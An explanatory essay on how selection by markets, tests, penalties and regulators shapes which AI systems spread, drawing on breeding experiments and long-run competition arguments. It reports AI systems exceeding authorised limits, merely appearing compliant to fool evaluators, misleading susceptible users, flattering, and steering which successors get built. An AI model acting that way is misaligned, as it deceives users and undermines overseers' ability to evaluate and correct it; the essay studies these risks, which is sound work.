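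Testing many versions is a sensible way to find a good one, but the winner's score will overstate its ability. Suppose a company tests ten versions whose true ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck in the voting adds variation with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 22 points, above the mean.

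Ability and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, so they also contribute equally to the winner's margin. About 11 of the 22 points are real and 11 are luck. In a fresh round of voting, the company should expect its winner to score only 11 points above the average version. The calculation gives different results when the number of versions or the amount of noise changes:

| Test | Winner's score above average | Real ability | Luck |
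|---|---|---|---|
| Ten versions | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Ten versions, four times as many votes | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Ten versions that are equally good | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 27 versions | 28 | 14 | 14 |

A rival that submits one version of average ability would expect to finish 22 points behind, although the true difference is 11. Other developers may then copy the winner's methods, believing they work twice as well as they do. A successor built on the winner wouldn't inherit the winner's luck, so it would start about 11 points above average.

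Even with luck removed, a high score doesn't necessarily mean high quality. If visitors like long or friendly answers, a version that writes them will do well in every round of voting, and its successors can inherit the habit. Collecting more votes would only help the company select for that habit more reliably.

Doing well on the leaderboard also doesn't guarantee lasting use. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, but by August its models had dropped out of the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter. Competitors were also improving quickly, so this doesn't prove that the private testing misled Meta.

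### AI systems as selectors inside laboratories

AI systems now help laboratories decide which ideas to try, which answers to use as training examples and which version of a model to develop further. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic made this estimate itself and notes that it used its own models for the ratings, so the figure will be too high if Claude tends to overrate work by Claude. "Leading" also means working under human supervision. A person could still choose which finished model to release even if Claude had led every project behind it.

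However, a supervisor can choose only from the options they are shown. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 ideas for improving the next model and passes ten to a researcher, who picks one. The researcher made the final decision but narrowed the field only by a factor of ten, while the system narrowed it by a factor of 100. If the system preferred ideas that made successors resemble itself, the researcher might approve one without seeing the alternatives.

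The share of work that an AI system leads doesn't measure this influence. A laboratory could measure it by sending researchers a random sample of the ideas the system rejected, without revealing its decisions, and comparing their choices with the system's. It could also record how often people overrule the system and what happens when they do.

AI systems can also shape their successors without choosing anything, by writing some of the example answers that new models learn from, as they do at OpenAI.

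The laboratory still controls the copying in all of this. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that models have become much better at the separate steps needed to copy themselves, but these controlled tests don't show that any model is spreading on its own.

### Why popularity doesn't identify the trait

A model can become popular for reasons unrelated to how it behaves. Suppose an app offers two assistants to 1,000 people. Eight hundred never change the default, and the other 200 split evenly between the two. The default assistant ends up with 900 users and the other with 100, even though the people who made a choice showed no overall preference. If the company swapped the default, the numbers would reverse. The company could find out which assistant users really prefer by giving each new user one of the two at random and recording who switched.

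Popularity can also cause the trait that seems to explain it. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those journals give to articles, had 29 times as many downloads as models without one. The DOI may make a model look more trustworthy, but it probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Developers have more reason to register a DOI for a model they expect to be popular, and models with a DOI may also have better documentation.

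Comparing whole model families doesn't solve this problem, because only a handful of large families exist and they differ in many ways. Qwen offers more sizes than most rivals, its best models score well, and new versions appear often. Any of these could explain why so many developers build on it. With five families and ten plausible explanations, several will fit the record equally well.

The A/B test of GPT-4o avoided some of these difficulties, since users in both groups had the same app and paid the same price. OpenAI learned from it that people liked the update as a whole. To learn whether they liked the flattery, the company would have needed to compare two versions that were equally accurate and up to date but differed in how readily they agreed with users, and to follow both groups for several months to see who stayed. If more people stayed with the flattering version, flattery would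 have helped retain users in that market. Whether it also gave the model more successors would still depend on what the company did with the result.

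## Deliberate selection by breeding, testing and licensing

Markets often favour traits that nobody chose, but people can also decide what they want and copy only the systems that have it. Animal breeders have worked this way for thousands of years. Experiments with hens and foxes show that breeders with a clear target can still get unexpected results, either because they chose the wrong unit of selection or because other traits seemed to change along with the chosen one.

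### Choosing cages instead of hens

Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes fatally. Farmers limit the deaths by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. In 1982, the geneticist William Muir set out to breed hens that could live together peacefully. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed each family in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family.

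| Measure (per year) | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The average hen survived about twice as long and laid about 30% more eggs per day, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation.

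Muir's unselected hens lived alone, so this experiment can't rule out that something besides breeding, such as better feed, helped the families in shared cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) report a fairer comparison in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*. They put three lines from the same commercial stock into 12-hen cages, with untrimmed beaks and bright lights, and counted deaths up to 58 weeks of age.

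| Line | How breeders chose parents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | At random | 54% |
| Commercial | By output in single-hen cages, for 20 more years | 89% |
| Group-selected | By whole families in shared cages | 20% |

The commercial line laid the most eggs when each hen had her own cage, but the group-selected line laid the most in shared cages. Twenty years of selecting the best individual layers had apparently produced hens that laid very well alone but treated their cagemates worse than their unselected relatives did. The commercial breeder may have changed other things in that time, so this isn't a clean test of individual selection, but the result is what theory predicts.

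Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out that theory. A hen's genes affect her own output and that of every hen she lives with. In a cage of n hens, her total effect is

effect on herself + (n − 1) × effect on each cage mate

Suppose an aggressive hen lays ten more eggs a year than average but causes each of her 11 cage mates to lay two fewer. The cage as a whole then lays 12 fewer eggs a year. A breeder who compares individual hens instead of whole cages will still breed from her. Selection on individuals can even move a population in the wrong direction. In one experiment with flour beetles, it was meant to increase the population but made the next generation smaller.

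Breeders can sometimes select individuals instead of whole groups. Muir and colleagues selected the heaviest quail in an experiment. The birds hardly improved when they shared cages with random companions, but they improved about ten times as much when they lived with relatives. A quail that lives with relatives suffers from any harmful habits it shares with them. Ellen and colleagues show that if all the members of a group are clones, selecting individuals always moves the trait in the intended direction.

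Copies of an AI model are clones in this sense. A benchmark that scores one agent at a time resembles a single-hen cage, because it can't detect an agent that finishes its own tasks by tying up servers that others need. If the developer instead runs a hundred copies of such a model together, the copies block each other's work and the model's score falls. Judging models by their individual scores is riskier in a mixed team of rivals, because one model can raise its own score by lowering the others'.

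Muir counted the survivors in each cage, so he didn't have to find out which hens were pecking. Other breeders have selected directly against pecking and reduced it within three generations, but watching hens takes too long for commercial use. Direct selection also ignores inherited differences in how likely a hen is to be a victim, whereas the number of survivors reflects both these differences and pecking. Developers who can't interpret an agent's motives could similarly measure how a whole group of agents and users fares, provided that they choose an outcome that matters.

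### Tame foxes and the traits that came with them

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. According to *Human Social Evolution*, he bred roughly the tamest 10% of each generation. Within ten generations, some foxes sought out human contact. Accounts of the experiment also describe floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and patchy coats, which Belyaev had not selected for. He concluded that selection for tameness had changed how several bodily systems developed, producing the traits that Darwin noticed in domestic animals.

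If Belyaev was right, selecting for one desirable trait can bring a set of other traits with it. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) challenges this. It traces his foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the 1880s and some of the animals were already unusually friendly. White patches and drooping ears had appeared on those farms before Belyaev began his experiment.

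Lord and colleagues say that a trait belongs to the domestication syndrome only if it appears or quickly becomes more common when selection for tameness begins, is more common in selected animals than in unselected ones, and is more common in the tamest individuals. They found no species in which any of the traits reported in the foxes met all three criteria. There is little fox data even for the second criterion.

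| Trait | Tame foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The original reports don't say whether these differences are statistically significant. Both populations were small and descended from few founders, so chance alone could have made a trait common in one of them. Nobody has published data on whether the tamest foxes are the ones with curly tails.

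In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues argue that the criteria are too strict and that domestic animals do share a small core of traits, though they agree there is little evidence that the same genes cause them all. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the only trait all domestic animals clearly share is tameness, which they share by definition. *The domestication of the larynx* defends Belyaev's account, citing a similar experiment in which selecting rats for tameness also changed their physiology and brain chemistry.

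Both sides agree that the foxes became tamer. This happened quickly because some founders were already calm, and selection made that existing trait more common. When Belyaev tried wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up. As with the foxes, selecting AI systems for docility should work fastest if some versions are already docile.

The three criteria are also useful for AI. In the arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents that wrote less were also less accurate within every condition. This kind of evidence is missing for the foxes' curly tails. Claims that selecting for warmth brings flattery, or that selecting for intelligence makes systems harder to control, need it too.

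### Selecting for test scores in a simulation

A breeder can select hens by counting their eggs, but AI developers often have to rely on tests that only partly measure what they want. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations in which test scores determine which models have successors. Each "model" is a set of beliefs, not a language model, and each belief has one number for its effect on the test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value.

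A model's chance of being copied grows exponentially with its score, and the parameter β sets how steeply. If one model scores 0.1 more than another, it is 1.1 times as likely to be copied when β is 1 and about 4.5 times as likely when β is 15. The correlation ρ between score and value represents the quality of the test. In the basic version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

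1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25% if the test is worthless (ρ = 0), about 10% if ρ is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect (ρ = 1). With the worthless test, selection raised the average share to about 35%, because it favoured any belief that scored well, and half of those were harmful.

The final scores averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of ρ, while true value rose from −0.03 with the worthless test to 0.40 with the perfect one. To tell the two tests apart, a developer would have needed an independent measure of value in addition to the scores, such as what happened to users later.

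Eicher next drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs scored equally well on average. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 32% also includes neutral-cluster beliefs that scored well and did harm. The neutral cluster contained some of these because its average value was barely above zero.

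In these runs, successors were exact copies, so selection could act only on combinations of beliefs that the founding models already had. Eicher then let successors swap some of their beliefs at random. With the strongest selection, this raised the average final score by 38%, from 0.70 to 0.96. But the models did no more good. With mutation, their average true value was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest. Mutation helped the population pass a test that didn't distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones.

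The last set of runs included several changes to the tests. Evaluators could add questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs or gradually get better at telling good beliefs from bad. The table shows how each change affected the results, compared with an unchanging test.

| Change | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Questions aimed at deceptive beliefs | No clear difference | −0.060 |
| Improving evaluators | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
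| Both, with mutation | No clear difference | +0.122 |

Improving the evaluators reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, and the combination reduced it by 8.7 points. Asking about a wider range of beliefs did not clearly change scores. Making the questions more similar raised scores by 0.137, which a developer might mistake for progress.

Scores can fall as evaluators improve even if the AI systems are no worse, just as marks fall when an exam becomes stricter. Eicher describes the lower scores as a loss of fitness that would be economically destructive, but they would hurt a developer only if customers compared them with scores from rivals' easier tests, which a shared standard would prevent.

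Eicher concludes that the combination improved all three measures, but the results show no measurable change in scores. Eicher also didn't test the changes in pairs, so better evaluators and mutation might do just as well without the targeted questions. The simulation treats beliefs as independent and adds up their effects, so it can't represent one belief that makes another dangerous. Its most useful lesson is that changing the questions wasn't enough in these runs, because true value rose only when evaluators also became better at recognising it.

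### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

A test affects which systems spread only if its result has consequences. Lo and Zhao add such consequences to their model of coexistence, in which people evaluate AI systems and cut the growth of any they judge to be self-directed, for instance by limiting deployment or computing power. The penalty π is the fraction of growth that a system loses, and ε is the probability that the evaluators misjudge an ordinary system.

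Systems can respond in four inherited ways. Self-directed systems accept the risk of a penalty. Compliant ones really help people, which uses a fraction c of their resources. Others only appear to comply, which uses a fraction c_D, or operate outside human control, which uses c_E. Compared with an unpenalised self-directed system, they grow at these rates:

- Self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- Compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
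- Apparently compliant: 1 − c_D
- Outside control: 1 − c_E

In Lo and Zhao's example, helping takes 10% of a system's resources, appearing to help takes 15%, and operating outside control takes 20%. Evaluators are wrong 10% of the time.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Apparently compliant | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
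| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

A weak penalty leaves self-direction the most successful strategy. A very strong one stops self-direction but also hurts compliant systems that evaluators misjudge, and then it is better to look compliant than to be so. Real compliance grows fastest only if

c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c))

In the example, the penalty must be between about 12% and 56%. If evaluators were wrong only 5% of the time, any penalty above 11% would work, even a complete ban. If they were wrong 20% of the time, the penalty would have to be between 16% and 28%, and if they were wrong 30% of the time, no penalty would work. So a regulator with poor tests can't make up for them with harsher punishments.

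The upper limit depends on the assumption that evaluators wrongly flag 10% of the systems that really comply but never catch one that only appears to. If they flagged both kinds equally often, real compliance would always beat apparent compliance in this example, because real compliance uses fewer resources. Raising the resources needed to keep up appearances from 15% to 20% would also remove the upper limit. Unannounced tests and checks on behaviour in real use might raise them that much. Before setting a penalty, it is therefore worth measuring how often evaluators clear systems that don't comply and how often they flag systems that do.

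### What remains when restrictions end

Penalties can make helpful systems common even when those systems would become less common without them. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which people stop penalising systems and support helpful and self-directed ones equally. If helping takes 5% of a system's resources, the ratio of fully helpful to fully self-directed systems falls by a factor of about 13 in 50 AI generations, or one human generation.

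This could be hard to notice at first. If one system in 1,000 was self-directed when control ended, self-directed systems would make up about 1.3% of the total after one human generation, 14% after two and 69% after three. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of milder cases, the average aligned share was still at least 87% after one human generation, although it was on course to fall to between 20% and 48%. An inspector who measured behaviour soon after the restrictions ended might conclude that the restrictions were no longer needed.

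The outcome also depends on how thoroughly people removed the unwanted systems. If no fully self-directed systems remain, selection can only favour the least aligned of the remaining ones, until somebody builds or trains a worse one. Eliminating a harmful type has a more lasting effect than reducing it to one in 1,000, which delays its spread. Either effect would last longer if people kept supporting the systems that help them.

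Restrictions that hold back an inherited behaviour can also hide it. The commercial hens' death rate of 89% came from an experiment with untrimmed beaks and bright lights. On a farm that trimmed beaks and dimmed lights, fewer hens would die, but their chicks would still inherit the tendency to peck. Similarly, a filter that blocks an AI system's harmful answers protects users while it works but doesn't change the system's weights. A successor trained from those weights may still give harmful answers without the filter.

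### The model OpenAI kept back

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal safety tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model is the result of the long first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to act as an assistant or agent.

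OpenAI's decision selected against one finished version and its tendency to exceed its authority, but not necessarily against the base model or the training methods. If the next model starts from the same base, that base will persist even though GPT-6.1 Astra never had public users. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o but deliberately built its warmth into later models. In both cases, a list of the models on sale would be a poor guide to which traits were still spreading.

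Whether the next version inherits the fault depends on where the fault came from. Later training may have caused it, for example by rewarding the model for finishing a task regardless of what it had permission to do. Starting again from the base model would then remove the fault, but repeating the same training would bring it back. If the fault was already in the base model, a new version could inherit it even if OpenAI changed the later training. OpenAI could investigate by training this base model in several other ways and using the original later training on a different base. If the fault appeared with the original training on both bases, the training would be the more likely cause.

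A laboratory that retrains a model until it passes its tests may still release a faulty one. Suppose that a properly repaired version always passes and a faulty one passes 20% of the time. If half of all repair attempts succeed, 83% of the versions that pass will be sound. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, just 36% will be, and the laboratory will probably release a faulty model. Because the same tests give such different results depending on how often repairs work, a developer should report how many versions failed before one passed. It should also keep some tests out of the retraining process, since the new version may otherwise learn to pass the tests without losing the fault.

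Withholding the release still helped, because it kept a model with a known fault away from the public and prevented customers from rewarding the fault through their preferences.

### What different rules would select for

Laws and proposals for controlling AI can be compared by asking what a system or its developer must do to survive under them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the central control of copying that Müller and colleagues want must be "absolute and complete". They want complete control because, by their argument about antibiotic resistance, partial control would favour the systems best able to escape it. But the rule governs who may copy a system and does little to determine which systems should be copied. An authorised chatbot that flattered its users would fully comply, so somebody would still have to decide which traits to select for.

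Hendrycks proposes designing AI agents' motives carefully, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Designing better motives changes what developers produce, so it mainly affects transmission in the Price equation. Those motives won't spread if buyers or regulators favour systems without them. Hendrycks's account of competition implies that constraints have the same weakness if they slow an agent down. Institutions can change who wins, for example by making every competitor accept the same constraint. By his reasoning, the first two remedies therefore depend on the third.

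Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers make acceptable risk a condition of selling in Europe, as far as the Commission can measure that risk. They resemble Lo and Zhao's penalty, and the size of the European market determines how much growth a developer loses. A recall takes a model away from customers, but it doesn't in itself stop a developer from training a successor from the same weights. The successor would also have to meet the Act's requirements.

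Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, and what they select for depends on what the auditor examines. If the auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, companies with good records and easily satisfied plans will do well, whatever their models are like. If the auditor runs independent tests, the model's behaviour in those tests will matter more. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may also favour lenient ones, and lenient auditing firms will then grow. Assigning auditors at random would remove that pressure.

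These approaches could complement one another. An audit can reveal a fault, a regulator can withdraw the model, and control over copying can keep the faulty weights out of its successors. Each would do less alone, because an audit with no consequences doesn't change which models spread, and a regulator who can't tell which models are harmful can make little use of the power to withdraw them.

### The costs of choosing

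Whoever controls the copying of AI systems also decides which ones everyone else can have. A government could use that power to suppress systems that criticise it, and a large company could lobby for tests that its rivals can't afford. Central control also makes selecting for the wrong trait more damaging. When there were thousands of dog breeders, one breeder's bad judgement affected only some dogs, but if a single authority rewarded the wrong trait in AI systems, every authorised lineage would shift towards it.

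Breeders have ways to limit this. Muir and colleagues could measure the damage in the commercial line because somebody had kept an unselected line for comparison. An AI regulator could require developers to preserve older models and run them through new tests. Ellen and colleagues warn that choosing whole families increases inbreeding, and advise breeders to limit it even though selecting only the best families would improve the average fastest. A regulator that licensed only the top-scoring AI lineage would have little variety left if that lineage later proved to have a serious flaw.

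Errors do harm even when a test has the right target, especially if dangerous systems are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a test classifies each kind correctly 90% of the time. It will flag 18 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, so about 84% of the models it blocks will be safe. Requiring a second, independent failure before blocking a model would cut the number of safe models blocked to about ten, but would let through about four dangerous ones instead of two. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a dangerous model can do. If one could cause a disaster, blocking many safe models for a few months may be worthwhile.

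Developers who follow a safety rule also compete with developers who don't. Suppose those who follow it start with 90% of the market and grow by 20% per cycle, while the rest start with 10% and grow by 50%. After ten cycles, the developers who don't follow the rule will have more than half of the market. If each cycle takes three months, that is two and a half years. A company that decides on its own to hold back a faulty model faces the same problem, because its decision doesn't restrain its rivals.

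Losing access to customers can reverse this. If losing the regulated market reduced the outsiders' growth to below 20%, they would grow more slowly than developers who followed the rule, even without inspections. For this to work, the rule would have to cover enough of the people who pay for AI. It would have less effect on a model whose weights anyone can download, or on a developer whose main customer is its own government.

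## Long-run arguments about what persists when humans no longer choose

Licences, audits and recalls work only while people have the power to enforce them. A few writers have asked what would spread if people lost that power, or if competition grew too widespread for anyone to control. They have no experiments or sales records to draw on, so they reason from assumptions about competition over thousands or even billions of years.

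### Agents that only compete

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes the idea that evolution tends towards more worthwhile forms of life. Some agents, which he calls eudaemonic, spend part of their resources on things that people value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play. Others put everything into competing. If these activities don't help an agent compete, agents that skip them will grow faster and eventually hold almost all the resources.

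Both of his scenarios involve minds that run on computers and can copy or alter themselves much faster than people can have children. In the first, uploads (people whose minds have moved to computers) can buy standard modules that do parts of their thinking better than they can, perhaps starting with arithmetic and then adding language and planning. Uploads who buy more modules do better, and eventually the population consists of efficient bundles of modules that have no conscious experience and so cannot benefit from the economy's continued growth.

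In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, music and love may have helped our ancestors to win partners and allies, but the most successful agents in a different economy might have no use for them. Bostrom doubts that such activities would survive as displays of quality that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, because agents that could inspect one another's records or code could prove their quality with less effort.

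Nobody knows whether the first scenario is possible. If flexible planning always involves consciousness, an upload that acquired planning from elsewhere would acquire consciousness too. The second scenario requires only that enjoyment uses resources without giving a competitive advantage. This is doubtful for people, who work badly without rest and company, but a designed mind might not have those needs.

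If the valued activities take up 5% of an agent's resources, a tax of slightly more than 5% on agents that skip them would remove the pure competitors' advantage. But if only one country imposed the tax, pure competitors elsewhere would keep growing faster and eventually dwarf it. Bostrom therefore argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes what makes agents successful. This would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. A singleton would also carry the dangers of central control on the largest possible scale, because it would have no rivals whose better results could reveal its mistakes.

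### Races for unclaimed stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, examines a race to colonize space that would be especially hard to coordinate. Colonists spread from star to star, and each colony grows for a while before launching "seeds", ships that can found new colonies. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so the first to arrive keeps them. Hanson also assumes that colonists vary, that colonies make their own decisions, and that the race has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

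The colonists who stay at the front are those who

maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

Here x is the distance from one colony to the next, T is the time between generations of colonies, and G is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. A lineage with G below 1 dies out. If G were above 1, some colonies could launch sooner with fewer ships, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. At a stable front, G is therefore 1, which means that on average only one of a colony's ships survives to found another colony, however many it launches.

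Two hypothetical lineages send out ships that travel 10 light-years at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Each colony in the first lineage grows for 180 years and then founds four more. Each colony in the second lineage grows for only 80 years and then founds one. The first lineage therefore advances 10 light-years every 200 years, and the second every 100 years. After 10,000 years, the second lineage has far fewer colonies, but it is 500 light-years ahead and closer to the unclaimed stars.

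This result doesn't depend on what the original colonists wanted, as long as some of their descendants are willing to hurry. Even colonists who fall behind the leaders rush to catch up instead of settling down to use what they have.

Hanson says that his assumptions aren't the only reasonable ones, and in later work (Hanson 2008) he makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom he quotes in the earlier paper, expected selection to work in the opposite direction, because aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their weapons before colonising much of the galaxy. But once a civilisation has colonies many light-years apart, one war is unlikely to destroy them all, so self-destruction would remove aggressive civilisations mainly before the colonisation race began.

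*Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so pass through many generations, which gives selection many chances to act. Selection would have far fewer chances if each trip were much longer. Covering a billion light-years takes 100 million generations in trips of 10 light-years, but only ten in trips of 100 million light-years. If one lineage grew by one part in a million more than its rival in each generation, the ratio between them would rise by a factor of about 10⁴³ over the short trips and hardly change over the long ones.

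### Competing first and spending later

Bostrom and Hanson describe competition in which caring about anything besides spreading slows an agent down. Carl Shulman replies that the delay could be tiny. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy lives and another that wants only to spread. The first can expand at almost full speed to the most distant galaxies it can reach, and only then turn its resources to welfare.

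Its ships would have to carry extra instructions for what to do at the end. But any ship already needs engines, factories and an enormous store of technical data, so Shulman estimates that the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the pure spreaders had travelled 10 billion light-years, the other civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

Even that difference would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race would end after some billions of light-years. Shulman also expects the instructions to stay intact during the journey, because computers can compare several copies of a file and correct errors far more reliably than animals can correct mutations.

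Hanson accepted that this strategy could work for colonists who controlled a large part of the initial frontier and were patient enough to race as hard as everyone else. He added that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The colonists would also need to be able to defend the stars they had settled, or they would have to keep spending on weapons the resources they had meant for welfare.

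An AI system that planned to help people after a thousand years of growth would be useless to anyone who needs help before then, such as a patient who is ill now. People deciding which systems to restore after a shock, as in Lo and Zhao's model, would also have no way to check the system's promise.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues more generally that whatever an agent wants for the distant future, it has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself. Selection therefore favours patient agents, but it needn't favour selfish agents over altruistic ones. Suppose investments return 5% a year. Patient investors reinvest all their returns, while the rest spend a fifth of theirs, so the wealth of the less patient group grows by only 4%. If the patient investors start with 1% of all wealth, they will have about 6% after 200 years and 99% after 1,000.

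If altruists own a tenth of the patient investors' wealth at the start, they will still own a tenth of it at the end. So the long-run outcome depends on what patient people want today. Christiano thinks people's long-term wants are close to the moral views they already express. His median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present.

He explains why history doesn't show this pattern. Animals mostly follow short-term drives rather than plans for distant descendants, and parents can't choose their children's values. A charitable foundation has to hire from the general population, so its staff gradually pull it back towards ordinary values. Machines could remove these obstacles if their makers could determine the values of the next generation.

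Developers don't yet have that control. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on user feedback, it learned to mislead the most susceptible users, which no developer would have specified. If small errors enter with each new generation, selection can favour the errors that make a system give more weight to growth and less to anything else. Patience doesn't guarantee good values either, because someone who wants to fill the universe with copies of himself can wait as long as any altruist.

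### How long a small advantage can compound

Suppose two populations start at the same size. One grows by 2.00% a year, and the other, which spends a little on things other than growth, grows by 1.98%.

| Time | Faster population relative to the slower | Growth of the faster population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.02 times as large | × 7 |
| 1,000 years | 1.2 times as large | × 400 million |
| 10,000 years | 7 times as large | × 10⁸⁶ |

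A gap too small for most statisticians to measure produces a sevenfold difference after 10,000 years. But the last column shows that neither population could keep growing for that long, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Growth would slow much earlier. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun emits about 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years. By then the faster population would be only about 35% larger than the slower one. Expanding to other stars would allow more growth, but the volume ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which over long periods is far slower than 2% a year.

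A larger gap would still matter. A population that grew by 1% a year would be about four million times smaller than the faster one after the same 1,500 years. The populations' relative size depends on the gap multiplied by how long growth can continue.

Competition can continue after expansion ends. If both populations can defend what they hold, the one that grew at 2.00% keeps about 58% of the total and the one that grew at 1.98% keeps 42%. If the faster-growing population can seize resources, its advantage keeps compounding even after expansion ends. Bostrom's warning is therefore most serious when agents can't protect their property and the valued activities use a lot of resources and can't be postponed.

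### When culture changes without selection

In his more recent writing, Hanson worries about too little selection. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that the world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, so customs have to suit conditions that keep changing. People admire activists who push for cultural changes that mostly have nothing to do with whether a culture will survive. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture, and health, wealth and peace mean that cultures rarely die. Hanson calls the result cultural drift.

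*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk Hanson gave in 2024, describes the argument's comparison with biology. Hanson holds that selection between species produces more adaptation than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. On this view, a world with one culture has lost the more important kind of selection. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that people have to infer abstract norms from examples and often get them slightly wrong. These errors could cancel out if everyone learned from different examples, but many people learn from the same films, songs and historical events.

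A calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose a norm starts at its best value and moves up or down at random in each generation, typically by one unit. A single world culture would typically be five units from the best value after 25 generations and ten units away after 100. Now suppose there are thousands of cultures, and in each generation the half furthest from the best value die out and copies of the others replace them. The survivors would typically stay within half a unit of the best value for as long as this continued.

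Drift and strong selection for a bad target can both leave people worse off, but they need opposite remedies. More variety and competition should help a culture that is drifting, but if users' choices are selecting for flattery, more competition will increase flattery faster. One way to tell drift from selection is to watch several separate populations. In the arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, selection repeatedly moved the token markets towards short answers, whereas drift would have moved different runs in different directions. With one world culture, or a handful of AI companies that copy one another, there may not be enough separate populations for this test.

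Some of what Hanson calls drift may be selection within a culture. An idea can spread from person to person because it's appealing, even if it weakens the culture as a whole, just as an aggressive hen can do well while her cage as a whole does badly. The culture would then change steadily in one direction rather than randomly.

A norm is adaptive in his sense if it helps a culture survive and grow, even if it doesn't help the culture's members. Pressure on girls to marry early and have many children, for example, could spread a culture while making many women's lives worse. Stronger selection among cultures would remove some harmful norms but promote others.

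### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose influence while they still vote, own companies and decide which AI systems to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI abilities, a plot by AI systems or an ecosystem scenario. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they can't run without human work and cooperation. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

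In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Most people can buy things because somebody needs their work. If AI systems did most of the work and governments didn't redistribute the proceeds, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work would lose 16% of its revenue under a policy that cut earnings by a fifth. If it got only 10% from such taxes and the rest from AI companies, it would lose 2%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to attend to their citizens. Norway is one exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong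 institutions may therefore survive if they exist before the state comes to depend less on its citizens.

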